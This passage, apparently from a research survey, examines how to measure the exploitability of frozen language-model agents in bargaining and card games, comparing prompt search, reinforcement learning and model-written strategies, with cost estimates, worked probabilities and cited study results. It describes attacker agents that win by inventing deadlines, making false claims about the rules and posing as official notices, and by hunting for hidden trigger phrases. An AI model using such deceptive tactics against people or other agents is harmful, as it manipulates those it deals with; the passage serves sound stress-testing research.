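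A small change in the seller can break this program. Suppose the seller's minimum price rises to 45, so it asks for 55, then 45, then 45 again. If the program accepts only at 40 or less, it repeats its offer until time runs out and earns nothing, although it could have earned 35. A better program would accept when the price stops falling.

But that program also has a weakness. If the original seller starts to ignore any offer that isn't higher than the last one, its price stays at 55, and the improved program accepts and earns 25. Offering 10 and then 11 would still have brought the price down to 40. With a language agent, one extra sentence in the prompt might cause either change.

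*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* warns that a search against fixed opponents may overfit to their particular flaws, and replaces its opponents with stronger ones as the search improves. A tester measuring the exploitability of one frozen target wants the search to find that target's particular flaws, but has to repeat the search whenever someone changes the target.

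A language agent would also be less predictable than this seller. Suppose it breaks off the talks with probability *q* when it hears an offer of 10 for the second time. Repeating the offer then earns the buyer 40 × (1 − *q*) on average, while accepting 55 earns 25, so repeating is better only if *q* is below 37.5 percent. As with the imitations described earlier, transcripts in which no buyer repeated a very low offer contain no direct evidence about *q*, so the tester has to repeat such an offer to the agent and see how it responds.

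### Can models recover a hidden strategy?

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested every step of this process, but on programs. The targets were 75 programs that language models had written for tournaments in five games, including poker and several battle games. A model tried to rebuild each hidden program from its behaviour. In each of five rounds, it saw the target play 20 opponents, and it could write up to five opponents of its own to see how the target reacted.

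The researchers then ran the reconstruction in situations that the hidden program had met in other games, and measured how far its actions differed from the hidden program's. The twelve models' reconstructions had between 34 percent (GPT-OSS-120B) and 72 percent (GPT-5) less error than a simple starter program. The reduction depends partly on the tools around the model. GPT-5.5 reached 83 percent when it used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with high reasoning effort.

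In a comparison of four models, the probing opponents improved the reconstruction in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, but DeepSeek v4 Pro accounted for most of the gain. Its average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.26 to 0.20, while GPT-5's fell only from 0.16 to 0.15. Stronger models designed probes with a purpose, such as an opponent that survives long enough to create varied situations, while GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that did nothing.

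Raw records usually worked better than written summaries of the target's behaviour, but not in Halite, a game of territory. Depending on the model, the final revision of a reconstruction was worse than an earlier version for 16 to 55 percent of targets.

In the final experiment, five models wrote counter-programs for 20 of the targets over five rounds, seeing the results after each round. Each model did this with only the rules, with the rules and the reconstruction, and with the target's true source code. For all five models, the average win rate was lowest with the rules alone, higher with the reconstruction and highest with the true code, so even an imperfect reconstruction helps an attacker.

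The size of the benefit is harder to judge. Rahmani and colleagues chose the 20 targets from those that models had reconstructed most accurately, which favours the reconstructions. But their prompt told the models to write a robust program rather than a fragile exploit, and a model allowed to write a narrow exploit might have gained more. GPT-5's advantage from seeing the true code also faded over the five rounds, as the version without the code learned from its results. For a strong model, playing the target repeatedly may be nearly as good as reading its code.

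These targets were also easier to study than a language agent because they were fixed programs, and most of their moves came from a small set of options rather than free text. The researchers also measured errors in situations that arise against ordinary opponents, but an exploit may depend on how the target behaves in rare situations, such as when a seller has just been offered 10 twice.

### Inferring the habits of language agents

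Nobody seems to have published the whole procedure for a language agent, from reading a frozen target's transcripts to writing a program and measuring its profit. But researchers have done several of the steps separately.

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, came close to the first half. They had four language models play rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots, in matches of 300 throws, and recorded 90,000 choices per model. AlphaEvolve then wrote programs to predict each model's next move. The researchers rewarded programs that were short and simple and that accurately predicted data not used for fitting.

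These programs predicted the choices of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 better than a neural network did, and predicted GPT-OSS-120B's choices about as well. They also suggest how the models differ. The program for GPT-OSS-120B tracks only how often the opponent has played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models also track which move tends to follow which, and the one for GPT-5.1 keeps an even more detailed record.

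The programs written by Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues suggest some counter-strategies, though the researchers built none. If GPT-OSS-120B responds to how often its opponent has played each move overall, an attacker could play rock often enough to make it favour paper, then switch to scissors. The programs for the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 each predicted the other two models' choices almost as well as those of their own model, so an exploit for one of these models might work on the others. However, the researchers present the programs as hypotheses that fit the data, not as the models' actual reasoning, and the bots in the study may never have tried anything like this attack.

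*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that models also have habits when they negotiate: they tended to favour either the buyer or the seller whatever the scenario, and GPT-4o-mini consistently favoured the buyer. A model can infer hidden information from how its opponent negotiates. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), a buyer reasoned from a seller's earlier moves that the seller's cost was probably close to $400, then calculated whether a deal was feasible.

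Such an inference doesn't guarantee a better deal. The informed agents that Cosentino and colleagues tested often conceded without getting enough in return. A tester may therefore do better by having a model describe the target's habits and a program or simulation choose the offers.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) divides the work between a language model and simulation in simple repeated games. The model reads the history and picks a label for the opponent's strategy from a fixed list, and simulated play against that strategy determines the next move. The list makes the inference easier, but the model can't label a habit that isn't on it.

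Liu and colleagues removed that restriction in the buyer-seller game described earlier. Before each of its turns, their agent does the following:

1. One model reads all past negotiations with this opponent and summarizes how the opponent behaves.
2. Another model thinks of five strategies and writes a possible next message for each.
3. The first model plays the part of the opponent, and the two models simulate the rest of the negotiation after each message.
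4. The agent sends the message that earned the most in simulation.

The result is a plan for one turn, not a program, but it is an explicit counter-strategy based on a language agent's transcripts. The opponent was usually Gemini 2.5 Flash. The seller's cost was $43 and the buyer's budget was $63. The table shows how much the buyer's average reward rose, compared with the same model under an ordinary prompt:

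| Method | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate replies with an opponent model | +3.0 | +10.0 | +4.8 |
| Score the five messages without simulating replies | +0.7 | +4.1 | −1.8 |
| Do every step within one long answer | +0.0 | +2.6 | +0.3 |

Simulating the opponent's replies clearly helped Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 as buyers. The evidence is weaker for Claude Sonnet 4 because each figure has a margin of about 1.5 to 2. Simulation mattered less when the agent was the seller. In that role, Qwen3's reward rose by 18.5 with simulation and by 18.1 without it.

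The last row suggests that asking a model to summarize, plan and simulate in a single answer works worse than using separate steps. Simply showing a model its past negotiations didn't help much either. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated 20 times with full records of earlier episodes, their rewards mostly stayed the same.

These gains don't measure exploitability, because the opponents also kept records of past negotiations and could change their behaviour. A frozen target should be easier to model, since every transcript comes from the same policy.

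Liu and colleagues also prove that the loss from planning against an imperfect opponent model grows at most in proportion to the model's total error over the opponent's turns. This bound guarantees a small loss only if the error is small at every point a negotiation could reach, not just at the points in the transcripts.

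## What does each method cost, and what does it miss?

All three methods improve with more play against the target, and play costs money. The main expenses are the episodes, the tokens the models generate, and any training compute. A tester also has to consider what access each method needs and how much of the work carries over to a new target. The studies described so far used different games, so their raw totals aren't comparable. It is easier to compare what each method would cost in the same game.

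### Pricing the methods in one game

The haggling game of Liu, Chen and colleagues is a convenient choice because they report their settings in detail. An episode has at most six rounds, and in each round the buyer and the seller each send one message of up to 300 tokens, so an episode has at most 12 messages and 3,600 generated tokens. Their reinforcement learning run had 60 iterations of 512 episodes, or 30,720 episodes, so it generated at most 110.6 million tokens.

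The prompt search by Wang and colleagues tested at most 60 prompts. Assuming 20 episodes per prompt, based on their final test, the search took at most 1,200 episodes. Generating the prompts took an assumed 1,000 additional tokens each.

The written-strategy method needs more guesswork. Hennes and colleagues ran 20 rounds, each with one program and up to ten revisions, which comes to at most 220 programs. A frozen target needs only one round, or 11 programs. The estimate below rests on four further assumptions:

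- The model starts from 100 transcripts of the target negotiating with another language model.
- Each program plays 20 test episodes.
- Writing a program takes 10,000 tokens, including the model's private reasoning. (The published rock-paper-scissors program is about 340 lines long.)
- The program puts its prices into fixed sentences, so only the target generates tokens during the tests.

| Method | Episodes | Replies from the target, at most | Generated tokens, at most |
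|---|---|---|---|
| Written strategy | 320 | 1,920 | 0.9 million |
| Prompt search | 1,200 | 7,200 | 4.4 million |
| Reinforcement learning | 30,720 | 184,320 | 110.6 million |

Only the last row follows entirely from reported settings. The other estimates could easily be several times too high or too low. The prompt search would take 300 episodes at 5 episodes per prompt, or 6,000 at 100 per prompt. Using all 220 attempts at writing a program would take 4,500 episodes and about 10.5 million tokens. Even the higher figures are well below those for the reinforcement learning run.

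The number of replies matters because companies limit how fast customers can query their models. At 60 replies a minute, the written-strategy method would take about half an hour, the prompt search two hours, and the reinforcement learning run 51 hours. Because of rate limits and cost, Piche and colleagues could do only one run against GPT-5 nano.

Every method uses more tokens when the target is a reasoning model. Liu, Chen and colleagues raised the limit to 4,000 tokens per message when they tested such models. If the target used all 4,000 in every reply and the attacker still used 300 per message, the maximum for the reinforcement learning run would rise to 793 million tokens.

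The table also leaves out the text that the models read. Before each reply, the target processes its instructions and the conversation so far. If the instructions take 1,000 tokens, the target reads up to 16,800 tokens per episode and writes at most 1,800. Reading is usually cheaper per token than writing, but over 30,720 episodes it can total 516 million tokens. In the written-strategy method, the attacker may also have a lot to read. A hundred full transcripts could contain 360,000 tokens, so it would make sense to summarize them once rather than send them all with each of the 11 requests.

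Tokens from different models also have different prices. For the prompt search, Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the attacker, and it writes about 2.2 million tokens. For the reinforcement learning run, Liu, Chen and colleagues used a much smaller open model, which writes about 55 million. If GPT-5.2's tokens cost 25 times as much as the smaller model's, the total cost of the attacker's tokens would be about the same for both methods.

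### Training compute and failed runs

Only reinforcement learning has to pay for training, and the updates themselves are probably cheap. The model that Liu, Chen and colleagues trained uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. With 4,600 tokens per episode, including the instructions, the run comes to

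6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 4,600 × 30,720 ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations.

A chip that sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish this in under two and a half hours. The actual run would take longer, because each update has to wait for 512 conversations to end. Liu, Chen and colleagues rented the training from Tinker, a service run by Thinking Machines Lab, so a tester doesn't need to own the hardware. If the target is a large commercial model, the conversations would probably cost more than the updates.

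Failed and preliminary runs may use more compute than the final run. Tabacof and Joglekar found that a small model can learn almost nothing at one learning rate and a useful amount at three times that rate. A tester who tries three learning rates in the haggling game needs 92,160 episodes. Hennes and colleagues searched over six training settings for their reinforcement learning baseline, and it still lost badly at rock-paper-scissors. Prompt search has fewer settings to tune.

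### Access and reuse

None of the methods needs the target's weights. Prompt search needs only the target's replies and the final payoffs. Reinforcement learning needs these and an attacker model whose weights the tester can change. The written-strategy method depends most on information about the target.

A finished prompt, trained model or program can play a new target at once, but its score is a poor measure of how much a new search would find. Measuring each target properly requires a new search. Wang and colleagues ran 24 searches, one for each combination of six targets and four games. At 20 episodes per prompt, those searches would take up to 28,800 episodes, slightly fewer than the one reinforcement learning run. Starting the next search from the old attacker can still save money.

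Programs are the attackers that take the least compute to use repeatedly. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment by Hennes and colleagues, a prompted language model needed 1,000 calls per match. Playing 16 matches against each of 43 bots therefore took 688,000 calls, while writing all the programs in one run took at most 220. The prompted model won more throws on average than the programs, but using a much larger model helped surprisingly little. Google's Gemma 3 averaged 167 throws ahead with 270 million parameters and 193 with 27 billion.

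### How much does training add to a good prompt?

The best evidence of what the extra spending achieves comes from the haggling game. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave other language models the same task as their trained buyer, with instructions to spend as little as possible and to quit if they couldn't stay within the budget. The prompt described the format for moves but included no strategy and wasn't adapted to the seller.

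OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at high reasoning effort, did best of these models. The table compares its average reward with that of the trained buyer, where 1 means buying at the seller's cost and 0 means paying the full budget or making no deal:

| Seller | Prompted GPT-5.4 | Trained 30B buyer |
|---|---|---|
| The seller used in training | 0.402 | 0.766 |
| Same seller, told to beg | 0.380 | 0.695 |
| Same seller, told to insult the buyer | 0.126 | 0.499 |
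| Same seller, told to be stubborn | −0.001 | 0.117 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.182 | 0.408 |

The trained buyer earned more against every seller, though both figures in the last row may be too high because they are affected by the inconsistency noted earlier in the trained buyer's 0.408. The difference in the first row is 0.364, with a standard error of about 0.023, so chance can't explain it. Both buyers in that row reached a deal in 92 percent of negotiations, so the difference came from price. The trained buyer kept 84 percent of the bargaining room on its deals, compared with 44 percent for GPT-5.4.

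The untrained 30B model earned 0.013 as the buyer. Training raised this by 0.754. Switching to a prompted GPT-5.4 raised it by 0.390, about 52 percent as much, without any practice episodes. A tester who stopped at the prompted buyer would therefore have found only about half of what the seller could lose.

This comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning beats prompt search, because it included no prompt search. A prompt optimizer like the one Zhang and colleagues used on GPT-5 might have helped GPT-5.4. The buyers also started from different models, and untrained buyers' rewards ranged from −0.218 to 0.402 with the same prompt and seller. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which covers more than 5,000 games and 30 models, also reports that more capable agents extract more from weaker ones. (It finds that extra reasoning doesn't reliably improve bargaining, too. In the haggling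 game, reasoning helped GPT-5.4 slightly but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's reward from 0.286 to 0.234.) Finally, the trained buyer faced a seller built on the same model it had started from, which may have made that seller easier to learn.

Comparing results across studies doesn't solve the problem, because the studies use different rules. For example, the seller in the haggling game has a filter that blocks the kind of loss-making deals that Wang and colleagues' attackers often obtained.

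None of these studies runs all three methods against the same language agent. Hennes and colleagues come closest. They compared written programs with reinforcement learning in the same loop, and the programs won easily. But their opponents were also programs, and they trained a small network from scratch. A proper test would give each method the same target, message contract and number of episodes. The same language model would write the prompts, write the programs and be trained with reinforcement learning. The test would also need to report results at several episode counts, because prompt search might well lead after 1,000 episodes and reinforcement learning after 30,000.

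### A cheap baseline: refusing to budge

Costly attackers should also have to beat very simple ones. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli et al., 2025) studies negotiations over how to divide items that each side values differently. It compares nine versions of language models with agents trained by reinforcement learning and with simple handwritten rules. It estimates how well these strategies do against each other, then treats the choice of strategy as a game itself and looks for its equilibria.

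One of the rules, a rigid strategy called "Tough", exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the least exploitable. All of these models are old by now, so the ranking matters less than the finding that an inflexible rule, which required no search or training, was enough to reveal the weaknesses.

A tester can build a similar baseline for the bargaining game in which two players divide 100 units and each has a cost of 30. The program demands the same share every turn and says nothing else. Suppose 20 episodes at each of four demands give these results:

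| Demand | Episodes with a deal | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 30 |
| 70 | 90% | 36 |
| 80 | 60% | 30 |
| 90 | 20% | 12 |

The best rule earns 36 after only 80 episodes. If a prompt search finds an attacker that earns 39, its messages may have added very little, since asking for the right amount could account for almost all of its profit. If the attacker earns 60, the messages probably matter, because no fixed demand earned more than 36.

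The published results lack this comparison. Wang and colleagues compare their optimized attackers with the same model before the search, and Liu, Chen and colleagues compare their buyer only with other language models, so it is unclear how much a buyer that just kept making low offers would have earned from the same sellers. Smithline and colleagues found that adding strategic guidance to a prompt reduced blatant mistakes. The prompted baseline should therefore include some guidance of this kind. Otherwise, the more expensive methods will get credit for fixing errors that a few extra sentences in the prompt would have prevented.

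### What prompt search misses

A higher budget helps only if the method can reach the weakness. Prompt search tends to stay near its starting prompts. With five rounds, the final prompt is at most five rewrites away from one the tester supplied. The search also keeps only the best four candidates, so it tends to lose tactics that work only after two changes. For example, a false claim about the scoring might fail until the attacker also learns to answer the target's objection. If the claim alone lowers the payoff, the search will probably drop it before a later rewrite can add the answer.

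The attacker model's tendencies also affect what the search finds, because the model writes both the new tactics and the messages. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 against every target, and messages posing as official notices appeared in all four games. Perhaps such notices work on many targets, or perhaps GPT-5.2 just tends to write them. Repeating the search with a different attacker model would help to tell these explanations apart, and might reveal weaknesses that GPT-5.2 missed.

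### Why reinforcement learning narrows

Reinforcement learning can move an attacker much further from its starting point, but it tends to settle on the first strategy that gets rewarded. Suppose an attacker invents a deadline in 10 percent of its episodes and gets a reward of 0.5 each time. In 0.1 percent, it makes a false claim about the rules and gets 0.9. It gets nothing in the rest, so its average reward is about 0.051.

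The total push that an update gives to a tactic depends on both its advantage and how often it occurs:

- deadline: 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.051) = 0.045
- false claim: 0.001 × (0.9 − 0.051) = 0.0008

The worse tactic gets more than 50 times the push because the attacker uses it 100 times as often. If training raises the deadline's share to 90 percent while the other kinds of episode keep their proportions, the false claim falls from one episode in 1,000 to one in 9,000. With 512 episodes per iteration, the attacker then tries the false claim about once every 18 iterations instead of about once every two. The false claim could still become more common again, since it earns more than the deadline, but a run of 60 iterations may end first.

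*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) found that reinforcement learning made attacks against models' safety training more successful but less varied, even against a frozen defender.

Penalizing drift from the original model can slow the narrowing, but Liu, Chen and colleagues set this penalty to zero. Another option is to train several attackers from different starting instructions. One could begin with deadlines and another with claims about the rules. Each attacker needs its own training run, however, and two may still end up with the same tactic.

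### Which weaknesses do written strategies favor?

A language model that writes a strategy needs some idea of what the weakness might be, so it is likely to do best with weaknesses a person could name, such as "concedes half the gap" or "folds too often". Almost all the predictors in the best rock-paper-scissors program from Hennes and colleagues look for familiar habits, such as copying the previous throw.

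This program also never experiments, because once it has a prediction, it always plays the counter. Suppose a target plays sensibly until its opponent chooses rock ten times in a row, after which the target plays only rock for the rest of the match. An attacker could give up any advantage for ten throws and then win nearly 1,000. The program would find this only by accident, since none of its predictors would lead it to play badly for a while as a test. Someone could easily write a program that does this, but they would first have to think of the possibility.

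Many weaknesses of language agents may be harder to name. A target might concede when a message combines a certain tone and length with a price ending in 7, though none of these has any effect alone. A model that reads transcripts would probably explain the concession as a response to the price or the argument. Reinforcement learning can reinforce the combination without explaining it, because the update will make it more common if the attacker happens to produce it often enough.

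### A weakness that appears once in 100,000 episodes

How often is often enough? Suppose a weakness shows up by chance in one episode in 100,000. In *n* independent episodes, the probability of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^*n*.

| Episodes | Chance of seeing the weakness |
|---|---|
| 320 | 0.3% |
| 1,200 | 1.2% |
| 30,720 | 26% |
| 69,300 | 50% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

Even the reinforcement learning run would probably miss the weakness, and a 95 percent chance of finding it would take about ten such runs. The weakness could still be serious: if it is worth 30 units to an opponent, an attacker who knows the trigger would gain 30 units every time. From accidental discoveries alone, the target would lose only 0.0003 units per episode on average, which ordinary testing would never detect.

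The calculation assumes independent episodes, which is generous to a prompt search. Its 1,200 episodes come from only 60 prompts, and episodes with the same prompt resemble each other. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 produces the trigger, and does so in 5 percent of its episodes. The overall rate is still one in 100,000. But the chance that any of 60 prompts is of this kind is 1.2 percent, and 20 episodes would then reveal the trigger only 64 percent of the time. The combined chance is less than 0.8 percent. If instead one prompt in 100,000 produced the trigger every time, the chance would be 0.06 percent. (These figures treat the prompts as random draws. A search that gets useful hints from its earlier results could do much better.)

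An attacker may also trigger a weakness once without learning to exploit it. If the reinforcement learning attacker hits the trigger and the next update doubles its probability to one in 50,000, the attacker would still expect to wait almost 100 iterations of 512 episodes to see it again, which is longer than the whole run. In a prompt search, one lucky episode worth an extra 30 units raises a prompt's average over 20 episodes by only 1.5. That may not be enough to keep the prompt in the pool, and the average doesn't show that a single message was responsible.

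As a precaution, the tester can save every transcript and look at the most profitable ones. Resending the attacker's messages from the ten best episodes, 20 times each, takes 200 extra episodes. Most of the high profits will be luck, but a real trigger should keep working, at least if it doesn't depend on what the target said earlier. A language model that reads transcripts is also most useful at this stage. It is unlikely to find a rare trigger in 320 episodes of its own, but it might recognize one from a single example among 30,720 episodes that it didn't run.

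### Running several methods

The methods miss different things, so it makes sense to run more than one. The attacker with the highest true expected payoff gives the tightest lower bound on V\*. Adding a weak attacker can't loosen the bound, as long as the tester has enough fresh episodes to identify the strongest one.

Small differences in method can change which weakness an attack finds. In the poker experiment by Hennes and colleagues, evolutionary search won the most from the player who always calls, while simple refinement did better against the one who always folds. The best single method averaged 49.3 chips per match over the three test opponents. Choosing the best of the three language-model methods for each opponent would have raised the average to 54.4. Running one method several times and keeping the best result can also help. In rock-paper-scissors, five runs with identical settings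 finished an average of 167.7 throws ahead, and the best finished 238.3 ahead. Part of the improvement in each case may be luck, because the same results were used to pick the best and to score it.

Keeping the highest of several measured scores generally overstates the winner's true payoff. If three attackers all have a true payoff of 40 and the tester measures each with a standard error of 3, the highest score will be about 42.5 on average. The tester should therefore use one set of episodes to pick the winner and a fresh set to score it. Publishing the other attackers' scores is also useful. If an attacker that sends no messages and makes a fixed demand does as well as a trained model, the target's problem is probably its prices rather than its gullibility.

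Testers can also use one method's findings in another. In the earlier example, reinforcement learning missed the false claim about the rules because the attacker rarely tried it. If a prompt search or a model reading the transcripts has found that claim, the tester can put it in the attacker's starting prompt. The attacker will then use it in many episodes from the beginning, and training can refine it.

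It seems sensible to start with the methods that take the fewest episodes. By the estimates above, fixed demands (80 episodes), a written strategy and a prompt search take 1,600 episodes in total, about 5 percent of the reinforcement learning run. Sometimes they will be enough. Against GPT-OSS-120B in the shared-project game, Wang and colleagues' attacker reached the payoff ceiling of 70, so no other method could have earned more. Against GPT-5.2 in the same game, the attacker averaged only 31.3. The remaining 38.7 could reflect good play by GPT-5.2 or a poor search, so a method that takes more episodes is worth trying in such cases.

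## How far below the true exploitability can a measured score lie?

A low score can mean that the target is strong or that the attacker is weak. An attacker can be weak because its method can't produce the best attack, because the tester doesn't know enough about the target to recognize that attack, or because the search didn't find it.

To separate these, let M be the set of attackers that a method could produce, and let V_M be the highest true payoff of any attacker in M. Let *a*_known be the attacker in M with the highest expected payoff given everything the tester knows about the target, and let *a*_found be the one that the search returns. Then, with every payoff measured against the same target,

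V\* − U(*a*_found) = [V\* − V_M] + [V_M − U(*a*_known)] + [U(*a*_known) − U(*a*_found)].

The three brackets are the expression gap, the knowledge gap and the search gap.

The rock-paper-scissors target with a password can have all three. It normally plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, but it always plays rock after one particular sentence. Suppose the attacker can't speak, and the tester has seen only two throws of scissors, one of rock and one of paper. On this evidence rock looks like the best counter, but the search tried only paper and scissors, and scissors looked better than paper.

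| Attacker | True payoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Says the sentence, then plays paper | 1 | |
| Best silent attacker: paper | 0.25 | Expression: 0.75 |
| Best silent attacker on the evidence: rock | 0 | Knowledge: 0.25 |
| Attacker found: scissors | −0.25 | Search: 0.25 |

Nobody can calculate these gaps for a real language agent, because V\* and V_M are unknown. But a tester can get some idea of which gap is large by relaxing one limit at a time. If the score rises sharply when the attacker can write its own messages instead of choosing from a menu, the expression gap was large. If it rises sharply when the attacker can read the target's private reasoning during the search, the knowledge gap was large. The knowledge and search gaps can't be cleanly separated, since a longer search also collects more evidence.

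### Sampling error can make a score too high

The expression and knowledge gaps can only lower a score, and the search gap nearly always does. Sampling error can lower a score or raise it, even above V\*.

Suppose a search tests 60 prompts that all have a true average payoff of 30. Payoffs vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 20, and each prompt gets five episodes. The standard error of each average is then 20 / √5, or about 8.9. The highest of 60 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.32 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning prompt will seem to earn about

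30 + 2.32 × 8.9 ≈ 51.

That is 21 more than it really earns. Its expected score in a held-out evaluation is 30. Using 20 episodes per prompt would reduce the excess to about 10, and using 100 would reduce it to about 5.

Real candidates are not equally good, and then noise has a second effect. Suppose the prompts' true averages also follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 10. The best of the 60 is then about 23.2 above the mean, but the search often picks a different one:

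| Episodes per prompt | Winner's apparent lead over the mean | Winner's true lead | Overstatement | Shortfall from the best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31.1 | 17.3 | 13.8 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 21.2 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 23.7 | 22.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

So a noisy search reports too high a score and returns an attacker worse than the best one it tested. Held-out evaluation corrects the score, but only running more episodes during the search can reduce the gap between the returned attacker and the best one tested.

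The held-out score has its own sampling error, though it is equally likely to be too high or too low. With 20 fresh episodes and a standard deviation of 20, the standard error is about 4.5. A tester who wants a figure that is very probably below V\* should report the lower end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval, which here is about 8 below the average.

### Calibrating an attack on games with known answers

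In some games, researchers can calculate the exact best response and see how much of its value an attack recovers. Timbers and colleagues did this in two-player Texas hold'em with four options: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. Their targets were three very simple players whose exploitability they could work out by hand.

They compared two attacks. One was a learned attacker, in which a neural network guides a search through possible continuations of the hand. The other was local best response, the poker-specific program that Lisý and Bowling used in the tests with 56 bet sizes described earlier. The table gives winnings in big blinds, added up over the two seats:

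| Target | Exact best response | Learned attacker | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 (100%) | 1.50 (99.7%) |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 (69%) | 2.31 (99.1%) |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 (98.9%) | 5.69 (64.6%) |

Each attack recovered nearly all of the exploitability of two targets, but only about two thirds of the third target's. The way local best response chooses an action explains its results. It updates the probabilities of the target's possible hands, then calculates, for each of its own options, the chance that the target folds immediately and the average result if the target doesn't. To calculate that average, it assumes that both players will check or call until the hand ends. It then picks the option with the highest value.

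Local best response makes an assumption about its target that is exactly right for a player who always calls. Exploiting a random player well requires planning several bets ahead, which local best response never does. This is an expression gap, so running the program for longer wouldn't help. The learned attacker's shortfall against the caller is probably a search gap, because it had access to the target's policy and could have represented a better strategy. Timbers and colleagues don't explain why training fell short.

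The same assumption explains how local best response can earn less with more bets to choose from, as it did in Lisý and Bowling's tests. Suppose the pot is 10 and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of winning a showdown. The program values a check at 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it bets 10, the target folds half the time, and the attacker wins 80 percent of the time when called. The bet is therefore worth

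0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 30 − 10) = 12,

and the program bets. But suppose the target would respond to a check by betting 20 itself half the time, with no better a hand than usual. Calling that bet is worth 0.9 × 50 − 20 = 25, so a check is really worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 25 = 17. A version of the program that can only fold or call has to check, and it earns 5 more. Timbers and colleagues saw this in their own tests too, where the program did better with two options than with four.

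Taking the better of the two attacks for each target recovers at least 98.9 percent in all three cases, which further supports running several methods. But these percentages are not a reliable correction factor. If an attack recovers between 65 and 100 percent in calibration and then earns 40 from a new target, we can safely infer that V\* is between 40 and 62 only if the new target resembles the ones used for calibration, and a language agent doesn't much resemble a player who always calls.

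Small changes to an attack can also affect the measured score. In Leduc poker, the learned attacker won 99.6 percent of what a best response would win against a random player when it stored its estimates in a table, but 85.9 percent when it used a neural network. Large games require the neural network because the table wouldn't fit in memory. Calibration takes little computation when the exact answer is available. Timbers and colleagues could calculate a best response in Leduc poker in 30 microseconds, while their learned attack took 150 seconds.

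### Reporting the fraction of the best-response payoff

Two studies from 2026 divide an attacker's winnings by those of an exact best response, which makes results against different targets easier to compare. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent that adapts to its opponent using the record of earlier hands. They tested it in Leduc poker against eight simple opponents it had met in training and twelve it hadn't. Exact best responses would have won from 0.52 chips a hand against a very cautious player to 3.21 against one that bets heavily with weak hands and holds back with strong ones.

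The agent won about 72 percent of the average best-response payoff against familiar opponents and 60 percent against opponents it had never seen. It won slightly more per hand from the unfamiliar opponents, averaging 1.16 chips compared with 1.10, but they were easier to exploit. A best response would have averaged 1.92 chips a hand against them and 1.53 against the familiar ones. An equilibrium player would have won 27 or 28 percent of the best-response payoff against either group.

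Murgoci and colleagues also ran the same agent with the record of earlier hands hidden. Its winnings fell by about half, to 0.54 and 0.52. The drop gives a rough idea of how large a knowledge gap can be, although an agent trained with the record may play worse without it than one that never had it.

The fraction of available winnings that an attacker captures can mislead when those winnings are tiny. In Kuhn poker, an even smaller, three-card game, one of the opponents plays so close to equilibrium that a best response wins only about 0.001 chips a hand. An attacker that averaged 0.01 by luck would seem to have captured 1,000 percent of the available winnings. Murgoci and colleagues leave this opponent out. It seems best to publish the payoff and the best-response value alongside any fraction.

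*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports what fraction of the best-response gain a more cautious attacker captured. The attacker starts with equilibrium play and tracks how often its opponent takes each action. It deviates only when the evidence of a weakness is statistically clear, and only to strategies that would lose no more than a set amount to a perfect opponent. In a small version of Liar's Dice, it captured between 67 and 100 percent of the best-response gain from opponents whose weaknesses it had confirmed. In Leduc poker, it gained an average of 0.209 chips a hand over 24 opponents, about 18 percent of the 1.169 that exact best responses would have won.

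Part of this shortfall is an expression gap, because the attacker doesn't use strategies above its safety limit. On a subset of six opponents, raising the limit from 0.15 to 0.30 increased the average gain from 0.160 to 0.234. Another part is a knowledge gap, because the attacker can't exploit a mistake it hasn't confirmed. In a larger version of Leduc poker, Li and Huang created three opponents that play perfectly except for a serious mistake in one rare situation. Best responses would have won between 1.30 and 1.39 chips a hand, but the attacker won nothing. The situation hadn't come up often enough in 800 hands to confirm the mistake, so the attacker kept playing the equilibrium strategy.

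More hands would probably have helped. The attacker also played twelve other opponents in the same game, whose small errors were spread over many situations. It had confirmed weaknesses in none of them after 800 hands, in one after 2,400 and in four after 5,000. When the target is frozen, the attacker doesn't need a safety limit, because the target won't adapt to exploit it. The attacker can also try a suspected exploit before the evidence is conclusive, because a failed attempt only uses up some episodes.

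### Bounding the true value from above

For a language agent in a game with free conversation, nobody can calculate the best response, so there is no exact denominator. The payoff ceiling is a crude substitute. Since V\* can't exceed the ceiling, the true value lies between the attacker's score and the ceiling, apart from sampling error. The table does this for two of the targets that Wang and colleagues attacked:

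| Game | Ceiling | Score against GPT-OSS-120B | Score against GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 70 | 65.0 (93%) | 39.1 (56%) |
| Auction | 30 | 29.2 (97%) | 16.8 (56%) |
| Trade | 80 | 60.3 (75%) | 36.8 (46%) |
| Shared project | 70 | 70.0 (100%) | 31.3 (45%) |

(The trade ceiling assumes that the price can't be negative.)

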